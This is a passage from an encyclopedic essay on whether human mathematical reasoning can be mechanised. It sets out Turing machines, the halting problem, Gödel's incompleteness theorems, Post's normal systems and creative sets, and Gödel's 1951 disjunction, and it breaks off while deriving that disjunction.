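# Whether human mathematical reasoning can be fully mechanised: the arguments of Gödel, Post and Turing

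## Machines, formal systems and the incompleteness theorems

Human mathematical reasoning can be fully mechanised if a machine that follows fixed rules could do everything mathematicians do when they prove theorems. As early as the 1680s, Leibniz hoped for a method of settling disputes by calculation. The question took its present form in the twentieth century, when logicians worked out exactly what such a machine can do and proved theorems about its limits. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931, and the English mathematician Alan Turing published his definition of a computing machine in 1936. Emil Post, a Polish-born American logician, had seen the outlines of both in 1921 but did not publish in time, as Stillwell (2004) recounts in *Emil Post and His Anticipation of Gödel and Turing*. All three men, and many philosophers after them, asked what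 these results imply about the human mind, and they disagreed.

The question is difficult partly because it has several senses. A machine can check proofs, provided someone has written them out in a symbolic language with explicit rules. In *Principia Mathematica*, the system by Whitehead and Russell that set the standard in the early twentieth century, the rules only rearrange symbols, so in principle someone can carry out a deduction without knowing what the symbols mean. A machine can also find proofs. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing described one that tries proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, and so reaches every provable formula of a standard logical calculus, though possibly after a very long time. He later told his former teacher Max Newman that he saw no essential difference between a machine for checking proofs and a machine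 for finding them.

If humanity lasts a finite time, a machine could match every proof that human beings will in fact produce, but this is trivial and reveals nothing about the mind. There will be finitely many such proofs, so the machine could simply store them all in its instructions and print them out.

The dispute is mainly about an *idealised mathematician*, a human reasoner with unlimited time, memory and attention. In this debate, *mechanism* is the thesis that some Turing machine outputs everything such a mathematician could prove. The idealisation is a large one, since no such person exists and it is not obvious what someone "could prove" without human limits. But without it, mechanism would be trivially true, because real mathematicians produce only a finite list of proofs, and some machine can output any finite list. Mechanism requires only that such a machine exist, not that anyone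 be able to identify it.

### Turing machines and the sets they can list

A *Turing machine* is an idealised computing device with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many conditions and scans a single square. For each condition and each symbol, the table specifies what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition to enter next. Started on a blank tape, Turing's first example cycles through four conditions. It moves one square right in each, after printing 0 in the first and 1 in the third. It therefore prints 010101 without end, using every other square.

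Since the table is finite, a whole number can encode it. Turing's code for the machine above is a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. All Turing machines therefore fit into a single numbered list. One of them, the universal machine, can read the code of any other machine from its tape and carry out the same computation. An ordinary computer is a physical version of the universal machine. From here on, "program" means such a code.

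A function on the whole numbers is *computable* if some Turing machine, given any number n, eventually stops with the function's value for n on its tape. A set of whole numbers is *decidable* if some machine determines, for every number, whether it belongs to the set. A set is *computably enumerable* (older texts say "recursively enumerable") if some machine lists its members one by one, perhaps for ever. Every member eventually appears on the list, but a number that has not yet appeared may still be a member.

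The programs that eventually halt form a computably enumerable set. A machine can list them by running program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, printing the number of any program that stops. No machine can list the programs that never halt, as the example below will show. If one could, the two lists together would decide whether any given program halts, because each program must appear on one of them.

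A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference whose application a machine can check. A machine can therefore list the system's theorems by going through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, testing whether each is a correct proof, and printing the last line of each one that passes. The converse also holds, though somewhat trivially. Given any machine that prints statements, one can count the record of its run up to the moment it prints S as a "proof" of S, and another machine can check that record step by step. Asking whether some machine matches the idealised mathematician is therefore equivalent to asking whether some formal system does.

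### The reach of the Church-Turing thesis

The *Church-Turing thesis* is the claim that Turing's device captures mechanical procedure in general. It is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, who proposed his own definition in the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states it as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning a finite set of exact instructions that gives its result in finitely many steps, that a person could follow with only paper and pencil, and that demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Turing argued for the thesis from the limits of what a person computing can take in and keep in mind at one moment, but he admitted that all such arguments are fundamentally appeals to intuition. The thesis gains further support from the fact that Church's definition, which works by repeated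 substitution, picks out the same functions as Turing's even though the two are very different.

The thesis concerns a person working by rote, so it leaves open what the same person might achieve by understanding the problem, and what physical devices in general can do. Logicians have described notional machines that could compute more than any Turing machine, such as one that performs each step in half the time of the previous step and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every actual physical system, including brains, depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsettled question separate from anything Church or Turing claimed in 1936. One can therefore accept the thesis and reject mechanism, as Gödel did. He called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt" but still believed that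 the mind surpasses every machine.

### A truth that a given machine misses

Suppose a machine M prints only true statements of the form "program p never halts". M may have a great deal of mathematics built into it. For example, it might print every statement of this form that follows from the standard axioms of set theory (assuming those axioms prove only truths). There is still a true statement of this form that M never prints, and one can write it down from M's instruction table.

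The construction requires a program that refers to itself. For any program q that expects an input, let q[q] be the program that runs q on q's own code. This new program takes no input. Let e be the program that, given an input q, runs M and halts if M ever prints the statement "q[q] never halts". Otherwise, e runs for ever. Let d be e[e]. By these definitions, d halts exactly if M prints "d never halts".

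Suppose M lists "d never halts". Then the comparison inside d eventually succeeds and d halts, so M has listed a falsehood, contrary to our assumption that it lists none. M therefore does not list the statement. But then the comparison never succeeds and d runs for ever, so "d never halts" is true even though M does not list it.

Adding the missing statement to M produces a different machine with a different program d′. The new machine still prints only truths, but it does not list "d′ never halts". The same happens after every further addition. So no machine lists exactly the programs that never halt, and therefore no machine can decide, for every program, whether it halts. People usually credit this result, the unsolvability of the halting problem, to Turing, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem itself to Martin Davis in the early 1950s.

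In 1936 Turing proved a closely related result, that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will go on printing digits for ever. He argued that if such a testing machine existed, it could be used to build another that goes through the whole numbers in turn and, for each number that encodes an endlessly printing machine, copies one digit of that machine's output. When the new machine reached its own code number, it would be unable to continue, because it would have to copy a digit it had not yet produced.

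The argument about d assumes that M prints only truths. Suppose M instead prints "p never halts" for every program p. Then d finds "d never halts" on the list and halts, which makes that statement false. Someone who has M's table but does not know whether M is reliable can construct d, but cannot tell from this argument whether d halts. That person can prove that if everything M lists is true, then d never halts. Much of the later dispute is about who is entitled to assert that d never halts without this condition.

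### The two incompleteness theorems

Arithmetic can express statements about programs. A Diophantine equation is one for which only whole-number solutions count; x² + y² = 3, for example, has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that each statement "p never halts" is equivalent to the statement that a certain Diophantine equation has no solution. A form of incompleteness follows, since no formal system that proves only truths can prove all the truths of this type. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, explains Gödel's own sentence along these lines. Gödel's theorems are stronger because they rest on a weaker assumption than that the system proves only truths.

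A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Let F be a formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and to proofs, so that "x is a proof of y in F" becomes a relation between numbers, which a calculation within F can verify or refute in each case. He then constructed a sentence G, the *Gödel sentence* of F, for which F proves the equivalence

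G ↔ no number encodes a proof of G in F.

The first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it, then has two parts.

- If F is consistent, F does not prove G.
- If F is 1-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G.

Roughly, F is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "some number has property P", where P is a property a machine can check by calculation. Gödel used a stronger condition. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough to show that F can prove neither the sentence nor its negation.

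The first part has a short proof. If F proved G, some number would encode that proof. A calculation within F would verify this, so F would also prove that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G. This means that no number encodes such a proof, which is equivalent to G, so G is true. G is clearly similar to "d never halts".

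The second theorem concerns Con(F), the arithmetical sentence expressing that no number encodes a proof in F of 0 = 1. If F is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, F does not prove Con(F). Primitive recursive arithmetic is enough for the standard proofs. The result depends on how Con(F) is formulated. If the usual notion of provability is replaced with the artificial one from Rosser's proof, F can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

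The route from the first theorem to the second is worth following. The short argument about G is itself elementary reasoning about numbers, and F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce it. So F proves the conditional

Con(F) → G,

or in words, "if F is consistent, then G holds". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, and the first theorem rules that out. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, identifies this formalised conditional as the essential ingredient of the proof. Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, adds that F proves the converse as well, at least where F extends the usual axioms of arithmetic, so that within F the two sentences are equivalent. A human being who looks at F and concludes "if this system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true" has therefore gone no further than F goes. To get ahead of F one would have to know that F is consistent.

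Gödel's 1931 proof covered one system similar to *Principia Mathematica* and certain extensions of it. A theorem about formal systems in general was not possible until mechanical procedure had been defined. Gödel credited Turing's work with letting him extend the result to "every consistent formal system containing a certain amount of finitary number theory", a remark that appears in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. This generality lets people apply the theorem to a hypothetical machine, such as one that models a mathematician.

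The condition about arithmetic also excludes some complete theories, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers. Neither theorem exhibits a truth that no system can prove. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a system that proves G in one line. A less trivial example is Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that standard arithmetic is consistent, which uses an induction principle that arithmetic itself cannot prove.

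### Consistency and soundness

A system or a reasoner is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation are never both true. But a consistent system need not be sound, as an example based on the second theorem shows. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, consists of basic axioms for addition and multiplication together with mathematical induction. If it is consistent, as practically all mathematicians assume, then it does not prove Con(Peano arithmetic), so adding the negation of that sentence as a new axiom creates no contradiction. The resulting system is consistent but not sound, because it proves the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

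Let c be the program that searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. The program never halts, but the new system proves that it does. No contradiction follows, because the system does not prove that c halts at any particular step. For each specific step, it proves that c is still running. The system also falsely proves that it is itself inconsistent.

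A consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic cannot wrongly prove that a program never halts. Suppose it proved "p never halts" when p does halt. A finite calculation would show p halting, and the system would prove that too, contradicting itself. But consistency does not stop the system from wrongly proving that a program halts. So it matters whether an argument about the mind assumes a sound reasoner or only a consistent one.

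### Hilbert's hope, and what others made of its failure

Before these results, David Hilbert, who held that every mathematical problem is solvable, had been working with his group at Göttingen towards axioms that would settle all mathematical questions, a proof that the axioms were consistent, and a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula is provable. The search for this method was called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann called the method a "philosophers' stone" in 1921 and imagined leaving the proof of theorems to labourers. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy did not expect such a method to exist and was glad, because it would have put mathematicians out of work. Gödel's theorems ruled out the complete axioms and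 were an obstacle to the consistency proof, and in 1936 Church and Turing each showed that the decision method does not exist.

Post concluded that mathematical thinking is essentially creative. Gödel concluded more guardedly in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. He favoured the first alternative, and he also objected to Turing that the number of states of the mind may grow without limit. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose claimed that the theorems refute mechanism, because a human being can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of any machine proposed as a model of the mind. Putnam had already objected in 1960 that seeing this truth requires knowing that the machine is consistent, and Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person may well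 be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Turing was more concerned with moving from one machine to a better one, and with machines that learn, than with any single machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail, but Gödel's disjunction does not depend on them.

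## Post: mathematical thinking as essentially creative

Post came upon incompleteness while trying to prove something close to the opposite, that a mechanical test could determine whether any given formula of *Principia Mathematica* is provable. In his doctoral thesis at Columbia University, he had found such a test for the simplest part of the system, the logic of "not" and "or". A formula there is provable exactly when its truth table gives "true" in every row, so a clerk could test any formula in a finite time. In 1920 Post went to Princeton for a year and set out to find a similar test for the whole system. Whitehead and Russell had meant *Principia* to contain all existing mathematics, so he was in effect looking for a single mechanical method for all of it.

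Post's approach was to ignore meaning. Urquhart (2008), in *Emil Post*, traces this to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who described a mathematical system as a collection of strings of marks. Some strings are given at the start, and the rest come from rules that do not depend on what the marks represent. On this view, one can replace complicated rules with simple ones, provided they produce the same strings. Post hoped that if the rules were simple enough, he could easily predict which strings would ever appear.

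### Tag and normal systems

One of the simplest systems Post tried was "tag", a game played on strings of symbols. His best-known example uses the symbols 0 and 1. If the string begins with 0, the player adds 00 at the end, and if it begins with 1, the player adds 1101. The player then deletes the first three symbols and repeats. From 1010 the string becomes 01101, 0100, 000, 00, 0 and then nothing. From 110111010000 it returns to itself after four steps, so it repeats forever. Every string Post tried either died out or fell into a cycle, but he could not prove that this always happens. The question was still open when De Mol (2013) discussed it in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*.

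According to De Mol's *Formalism. The Success(es) of a Failure* (2016), Post worked on tag for nine months. He solved the case with two symbols and two deletions per step, and considered this the main success of his year. Slightly larger cases led to what he called "an overwhelming confusion of classes of cases", and more and more of them depended on problems in ordinary number theory. He had hoped those problems would dissolve when translated into such a primitive form. In 1961 Marvin Minsky proved that no machine can decide, for every tag system and every starting string, whether the string eventually dies out.

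In the late summer of 1921 Post arrived at a form of rule very similar to tag. A *normal system* has one starting string and finitely many rules, each of the form

gP → Pg′.

Such a rule takes any string that begins with the fixed string g, removes g from the front and attaches g′ at the end. With g = 10 and g′ = 0, for example, it turns 1011 into 110. Post proved that normal systems can reproduce the results of a much wider class of rules, which may combine several earlier strings and add symbols anywhere. One system in the wider class starts with a, b, aa and bb, and its rules add the same letter to both ends of any string already obtained. It generates exactly the palindromes in a and b. Some normal system also generates them, using extra letters in intermediate steps. Post reduced the logic of "all" and "some" to normal systems in the same way. He was confident that the rest of *Principia*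 would follow, though he never worked out all the details.

Post had wanted this simplification, but it ruined his plan. If rules this simple can do everything that *Principia* does, predicting their results must be as hard as mathematics. Post then proposed that normal systems can generate every set of strings that a finite process can generate. Under plausible assumptions this is equivalent to the Church-Turing thesis, and he reached it about fifteen years before Church and Turing published.

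### From the thesis to incompleteness

There seemed to be an obvious counterexample. Let a string of n a's stand for the number n, and list all the normal systems. Let D be the set of numbers n such that the nth system does not generate n. For every n, exactly one of D and the output of the nth system contains n, so no normal system generates D. Yet it seems we could generate D from its definition by going through the numbers in order, checking whether the nth system generates n, and writing n down if it does not.

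Either the thesis is false or nobody can follow this recipe. Post kept the thesis and concluded that no finite process determines, in every case, whether a given normal system generates a given string. He later wrote that he had been greatly influenced by hearing of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Incompleteness follows from the fact that no finite process generates D. If a formal system proves statements of the form "the nth system does not generate n", and all the ones it proves are true, then listing them generates some members of D but not all. So at least one true statement of this form is not a theorem.

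Post thought the important point was the kind of question left open. *Post's Problem of Creativity and \`Nature as Infinite Intelligence'* (Marciszewski, 1998) reprints a footnote in which Post remarked that experience with the axioms of choice and infinity had already led people to expect gaps in the upper reaches of logic. His result showed gaps even in a fixed and very definite subject, namely whether a given string ever appears in a given system. It also showed that logicians can always extend a system to make it more complete.

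### Why Post did not publish

One obstacle was the generality of the result, which depends on the thesis. Post wanted to establish the thesis first, through a "psychological analysis of the mental processes" involved in symbolic work, which he believed were simple enough to describe exhaustively. Urquhart calls the search quixotic, since it is probably impossible to prove with complete certainty that an exact concept matches an informal one. Post could instead have proved incompleteness for *Principia* alone, as Gödel did. He told Gödel in 1938 that this had seemed foolish labour while the general analysis was still in prospect, and added that nothing he had done could have replaced "the splendid actuality of your proof".

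Post also had reason to expect a poor reception. During his year at Princeton, the *Annals of Mathematics* had returned another of his papers with a mixed report and no commitment to publish. His first attack of manic-depressive illness came just after the discoveries of 1921, and a second ended his teaching at Cornell University. For much of the 1920s he supported himself by teaching at a high school in New York.

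In 1941 Post submitted a long account of his early work to the *American Journal of Mathematics*. The editor, Hermann Weyl, rejected it the following March. Weyl had little doubt that the work had been denied due recognition twenty years earlier, but wrote that "we cannot turn the clock back". In a passage Stillwell quotes, he consoled Post that most of the leading American logicians knew in a general way that Post had anticipated later results. The journal published only the reduction to normal systems, in 1943. Post's former student Martin Davis published the full account in 1965, eleven years after Post's death. The main evidence for what Post knew in 1921 is therefore his own later account, and the diary he quoted in it is not among his papers in Philadelphia.

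### The argument for creativity

The mathematical part of Post's 1941 account ends with the sentence "A complete symbolic logic is impossible." Post then gave a formulation he considered better: "The Logical Process is Essentially Creative." He explained that the mathematician is much more than a clever being who does quickly what a machine could do eventually. No machine would give a complete logic, because "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) lists this argument among the forerunners of Lucas's and reports that Post dated the thought to 1924.

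The reasoning seems to be as follows. Someone builds a machine that lists truths of the form "the nth system does not generate n". Knowing how the machine works, the builder can find a normal system with the same output. If that system is number 500, say, the builder can correctly conclude that it does not generate 500, a truth that the machine does not list.

Post expected the discovery to turn mathematicians away from the axiomatic approach that had dominated for some decades, and to bring "a return to meaning and truth". He was amazed that, ten years after Gödel's paper, his colleagues had concluded only that mathematics needs many formal systems instead of one. But the theorem directly supports only their modest conclusion. A claim about human thought also requires knowing what the builder contributes when going beyond the machine, and Post's 1944 paper lets us state that contribution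 exactly.

### Creative sets

The paper grew out of an address to the American Mathematical Society and restates the subject in terms of computably enumerable sets. These are the sets W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, where Wᵢ is the set of numbers that program i lists. The complement of a set is the set of whole numbers outside it.

A computably enumerable set C is *creative* if there is a computable function f such that, whenever Wᵢ lies in the complement of C, f(i) is in the complement of C but not in Wᵢ.

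In other words, given any program that lists only non-members of C, the function produces another non-member that the program misses.

The usual example is the set

K = {i : i ∈ Wᵢ},

which contains the number of every program that lists its own number. (Post's own example encoded all pairs of a system and a number it generates, and K corresponds to the diagonal of that set.) K is computably enumerable, since a machine can run all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and print i whenever program i prints i.

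K is creative, and the function is f(i) = i. To prove this, suppose that Wᵢ lies in the complement of K. If i were in Wᵢ, then i would be in K by the definition of K, but Wᵢ contains no members of K. So i is not in Wᵢ, and by the same definition i is not in K. The number i is therefore a non-member of K that program i does not list.

One can use this fact to build a list of non-members of K, starting from the empty set. Suppose program 12 prints nothing. Then W₁₂ is empty, so it contains no members of K, and therefore 12 is not in K. If program 40 prints only 12, then 40 is not in K either. If program 95 prints only 12 and 40, then 95 is the next non-member. A single program can continue in this way for ever, writing each new program as it goes, and so list infinitely many non-members. That program's own number is also not in K, and it is not on the list. One can add this number and continue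 through further infinite stages, but no program lists the whole complement of K.

Gödel's theorem is a special case of Post's result. Let F be a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let program g search through the theorems of F and print n whenever it finds the theorem "n is not in K". F never wrongly proves that a computation fails to produce a result, so W_g contains only non-members of K. Therefore g is not in K, and F does not prove this. The statement "g is not in K" plays the role of the Gödel sentence, and a machine can compute g from the axioms and rules of F. Post removes the coding of proofs and the sentence that refers to its own provability. He relies instead on the fact that every mechanical list of truths of this type has a program, which leads to a truth missing from the list.

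### What the new step requires

For K, the step beyond the machine is to write down the machine's own number. A second machine can do this as easily as a person can, by taking any number i and printing "i is not in K".

However, as in the earlier argument about halting programs, the new statement is guaranteed to be true only if the original machine makes no errors, which here means that Wᵢ contains no members of K. Neither a person nor a machine can learn from the construction whether this condition holds. Stillwell reaches the same conclusion in his version of Post's proof, where the "extra smarts" needed to outdo a system are the ability to recognise that its theorems are true. He thinks that people can do this for modest systems of number theory, because they know what the axioms mean, but that claiming to do it for *Principia* takes "a lot of chutzpah".

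Post's remark is therefore correct about machines that people know to be reliable. But adding the reliability of such a machine to its axioms gives a second machine that also proves the missing theorem. If people have a lasting advantage, it must be their ability to recognise which machines are reliable. Post's construction assumes this ability but does not show that it goes beyond what a machine could do.

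The technical concept of creativity does not mark out anything human either. A creative set is computably enumerable by definition, so some machine lists all its members. Raatikainen (2020) points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that the theorems of any formal theory containing Robinson arithmetic form a creative set if the theory is consistent. This is true of the strongest set theories and of Robinson arithmetic itself, which cannot even prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers.

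In 1955 the logician John Myhill proved that all creative sets are computably isomorphic. This means that for any two creative sets A and B, a computable rule pairs the whole numbers one-to-one with themselves so that members of A go with members of B, and non-members with non-members. He showed that for any computably enumerable set and any creative set, a computable one-to-one function translates questions about membership in the first into questions about membership in the second. Creative sets are themselves computably enumerable, so any two translate into each other, and a back-and-forth procedure combines the two translations into a single pairing.

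The pairing does not depend on what the sentences mean, so it might match a simple sum in Robinson arithmetic with a deep theorem of set theory. Raatikainen concludes that computability theory is too coarse to distinguish weak theories from strong ones. For the same reason, it could not distinguish human mathematics from Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms. If the theorems of the idealised mathematician formed a creative set, mechanism would be true, because a machine could list them.

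The 1944 paper also describes sets for which the step to a new truth is not mechanical. A computably enumerable set S is *simple* if its complement is infinite but has no infinite computably enumerable subset. We can construct one by running every program i until it prints a number greater than 2i, and putting the first such number into S. Every program that lists infinitely many numbers contributes a member to S, so its list cannot lie entirely in the complement. At most n of the numbers up to 2n ever enter S, since only the programs numbered below n can contribute them, so infinitely many numbers stay out.

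Post called a computably enumerable set "creative" if a computable procedure can take any machine that correctly lists non-members of the set and find a non-member that the machine misses. Outdoing a reliable machine is therefore routine for creative sets, and a simple set would be a harder test. If S is a simple set, infinitely many statements of the form "n is not in S" are true, but a consistent formal system containing Robinson arithmetic can prove only finitely many of them. No computable function turns each correct list of non-members of S into a longer one, because applying it repeatedly, starting from the empty list, would generate infinitely many non-members, which no machine can do for a simple set. If idealised mathematicians could go on for ever proving new statements of this form without making a mistake, no machine could match them and mechanism would be false, but nothing in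 Post's argument suggests that they can.

### The machine-man

Post saw that his argument did not refute mechanism. In the appendix to the 1941 account, which Krajewski quotes in English, he wrote, "The conclusion that man is not a machine is invalid." All that follows, he continued, is that people cannot "construct a machine which can do all the thinking" they can do. To illustrate the point, Post imagined that someone could construct a kind of machine-man who would prove a similar theorem about his own mental acts. Krajewski's earlier book chapter, *Twierdzenie Gödla a (nie)mechaniczność umysłu*, gives this remark in Polish translation in a footnote.

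This reflection may be older than the claim it qualifies, although Krajewski presents it as later. Urquhart reports that, after an introduction, the appendix consists of extracts from Post's diary for 1916 to 1922. In any case, Post submitted both passages in the same paper, so he presumably did not intend the slogan about creativity as a proof that the mind is not a machine.

The machine-man is a good counterexample, though Post left the details to the reader. A robot could reason from fixed axioms and study the designs of other machines. Whenever it proved that a machine makes no errors, it would find and assert a true statement that the machine cannot prove. It could also prove that, for every machine it designs and proves correct, it can prove a theorem that the machine cannot. The robot could then call its logical process essentially creative with as much justification as Post, even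 though it is a machine. There is no contradiction, because the robot cannot prove its own complete program correct.

Even Post's weaker claim goes a little too far. The argument applies only to a machine that has been proved correct. Suppose that engineers, by copying a brain or by trial and error, built a machine that proved everything the idealised mathematician could prove, and nothing false. The incompleteness theorems do not rule out such a machine, and imply only that nobody could prove it correct. Post's claim can stand if "construct" means building something while fully understanding what it will do, but then it concerns what people can understand about a machine and leaves open what the machine can do.

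In his diary, Post describes what creativity is like more fully than he explains why a machine should lack it. According to Marciszewski, he wrote that any proof mixes creative and uncreative parts. The uncreative parts are symbols laid out in space, while the creative parts belong to a stream of consciousness in time, and the mind may be unaware of them. The magazine Inference (2018) quotes a passage about a "psychic ether" in which intuitions and hunches form before they become clear symbols. These are plausible descriptions of how it feels to find a proof, but an unconscious process may still be mechanical.

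### A hypothesis about Homo sapiens

In 1936 Post published a second version of his thesis, which began from what a person does when solving a problem. A worker follows numbered instructions while moving along an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move left or right, and check whether the current box is marked. This is almost exactly Turing's machine, and Post arrived at it independently. He wanted the description to have "psychological fidelity", which De Mol takes to mean that it should capture every process people can set up to solve a problem. To test it, he planned to devise wider and wider formulations and prove that each reduces to the original. His notebooks contain an attempt with rules that operate on a two-dimensional space.

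Post objected when Church presented the identification of calculability with an exact mathematical concept as a definition. He regarded it as a working hypothesis that might, with enough success, become a natural law. He wrote that calling it a definition hides "a fundamental discovery in the limitations of the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" and blinds people to "the need of its continual verification".

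Post believed that human mathematics is both creative and limited. The limit applies to general methods, since no finite process that people can set up will decide, for all normal systems, which strings they generate. Mathematicians need creativity for particular cases that their existing methods do not settle. The two are compatible because a family of questions may have no general method even if people can answer each question in it.

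Post's letters to Church show that he was confident in Church's thesis but not certain of it. In 1937 he offered to bet a thousand dollars to one that every effectively calculable function is recursive in Church's exact sense, and said that he would need five years to save the money. But he would not stake his "immortal" soul on it, as he thought he would have to if the thesis were a definition. A year earlier he had asked Church whether we have "so fathomed all our own powers" that we can call a problem absolutely unsolvable for us.

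It is hard to say what would verify the thesis. Any finite record of human answers agrees with the output of some machine, so no such record could refute the thesis on its own. The evidence has to come from the repeated failure to find a wider kind of process, and from studying how people calculate. In a notebook of February 1938, Post acknowledged that Turing had taken this study further by assuming that a person computing has only finitely many states of mind. Post had not made that assumption himself, but thought it should become a cornerstone of the theory "if verified".

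## Gödel: either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable

Post had rejected the conclusion that man is not a machine, but Gödel drew it in the late 1930s, in two texts that he did not publish. Both arguments rely on the unproven premise that human beings can solve every problem of a certain kind. In 1951 he made a weaker claim, which allows that this premise may be false.

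### The claims of the late 1930s

In the spring of 1939, Gödel described two imaginary machines in an introductory logic course at the University of Notre Dame (quoted in Sieg 2006, *On mind & Turing's machines*). One had a crank, and each turn would make it write down a tautology of predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some". By a tautology Gödel meant a formula that is true however one interprets its predicates. Each tautology would appear after enough turns. The other machine was a typewriter for the simpler logic of "not" and "or", for which Post had found a test. It would ring a bell whenever someone typed in a tautology and otherwise stay silent.

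Gödel called the crank machine "a thinking machine in the literal sense of the word", since it would completely replace thinking in the derivation of formulas. But Church and Turing had proved that nobody can build a typewriter that rings for exactly the valid formulas of predicate logic. Gödel concluded that a machine will never be able to replace the human mind "already for this comparatively simple question".

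This does not follow. The theorem rules out a machine that answers every question of this kind correctly, but people have no method for answering them all either. If they had a method they could follow by rote, then by the Church-Turing thesis a machine could follow it too. In practice, logicians take formulas one at a time, proving some and finding counterexamples to others.

The crank machine eventually confirms every tautology, so any human advantage must lie in recognising formulas that are not tautologies. A machine can refute many of these by testing finite collections one by one, but some formulas have only infinite counterexamples. For example, the formula stating that every ordering has a last element is true of any finite collection but false of the whole numbers, which have no last element. People see this at once, but a programmer could also give a machine this counterexample.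 To surpass every machine, people would have to recognise more of these formulas than any single machine can, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they do.

At about the same time, Gödel drafted a lecture on Diophantine propositions, but he probably never delivered it. The lecture begins with Hilbert's conviction that every precisely formulated mathematical question has an answer. Gödel took this to mean that every mathematical proposition has either a proof or a disproof, where a proof "starts from evident axioms and proceeds by evident inferences". He argued that no formal system captures all such proofs, even in number theory, but that Hilbert's conviction "remains entirely untouched". He restated the result as saying that mathematical reasoning cannot be mechanised, and wrote that "it will never be possible to replace the mathematician by a machine".

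This argument is better than the one from Notre Dame, because it works if Hilbert was right that every truth of arithmetic has a proof from evident axioms. No machine can list exactly those truths, so in that case no machine could list exactly what mathematicians can prove. But Gödel needed Hilbert's conviction to be true, and "untouched" means only that the incompleteness theorems do not refute it.

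Sieg notes Gödel's "penchant for overly dramatic formulations concerning the human mind" but considers it uncontroversial that mathematical reasoning cannot be mechanised. This is uncontroversial if it means that no formal system proves all the truths of number theory and nothing false, but as a claim about what mathematicians can prove, it is the point in dispute.

### Objective and subjective mathematics

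Gödel returned to the subject on 26 December 1951 at Brown University, in the twenty-fifth Josiah Willard Gibbs lecture of the American Mathematical Society. Barcsák (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Logic* that the lecture first appeared in print in 1995, so Lucas and Penrose could not draw on it for their original arguments.

The lecture, whose Polish translation is *O pewnych zasadnicznych twierdzeniach dotyczących podstaw matematyki i wnioskach z nich płynących* (Gödel, 2018), starts from what Gödel called the inexhaustibility of mathematics. Set theory begins with the whole numbers, then adds sets of whole numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. One can then collect everything so far and continue from there. Each level has its own axioms, and there is no last level. Each new axiom solves some problems about whole numbers that the earlier axioms left open. Gödel estimated that 99.9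 per cent of the mathematics of his day stayed within the first three levels. He thought this might help explain why mathematicians had not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The problems Gödel had in mind concern polynomials with integer coefficients, in which some variables are treated as unknowns and the others as parameters. For a given polynomial P, the problem is to determine whether P = 0 has an integer solution for every integer choice of the parameters. With x as the unknown and y as the parameter, the answer for 2x − y² − y = 0 is yes, because y² + y is always even. The answer for 2x − y = 0 is no, because it has no solution when y is odd. Gödel called these Diophantine problems and noted that polynomials of degree 4 or less are enough for his purposes. Every formal system that proves no false statements of this type leaves some of these problems undecided.

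He then turned to the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose someone specifies a formal system and claims that it contains all of mathematics and that they see with mathematical certainty that all its axioms and rules are correct. Gödel observed that this person contradicts themselves, because anyone who sees that the axioms and rules are correct also sees that they are consistent, which the system cannot prove. In a footnote he added that a more cautious person avoids the contradiction by saying only that they expect to find the axioms true one after another.

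Gödel said that whether a formal system could contain all of mathematics depends on what "mathematics" means. He distinguished *objective mathematics*, which consists of all true mathematical propositions, from *subjective mathematics*, which consists of all those that humans can demonstrate. No formal system with correct axioms and rules contains all of objective mathematics, because the system is consistent but cannot prove that it is. But Gödel conceded that some finite rule might produce every axiom that people can find evident, although they could never be mathematically certain that everything it produced was correct.

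### The derivation of the disjunction

Suppose there is such a rule. Koellner (2018) sets out the consequences in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let K be subjective mathematics, and let F be the formal system whose axioms the rule produces.

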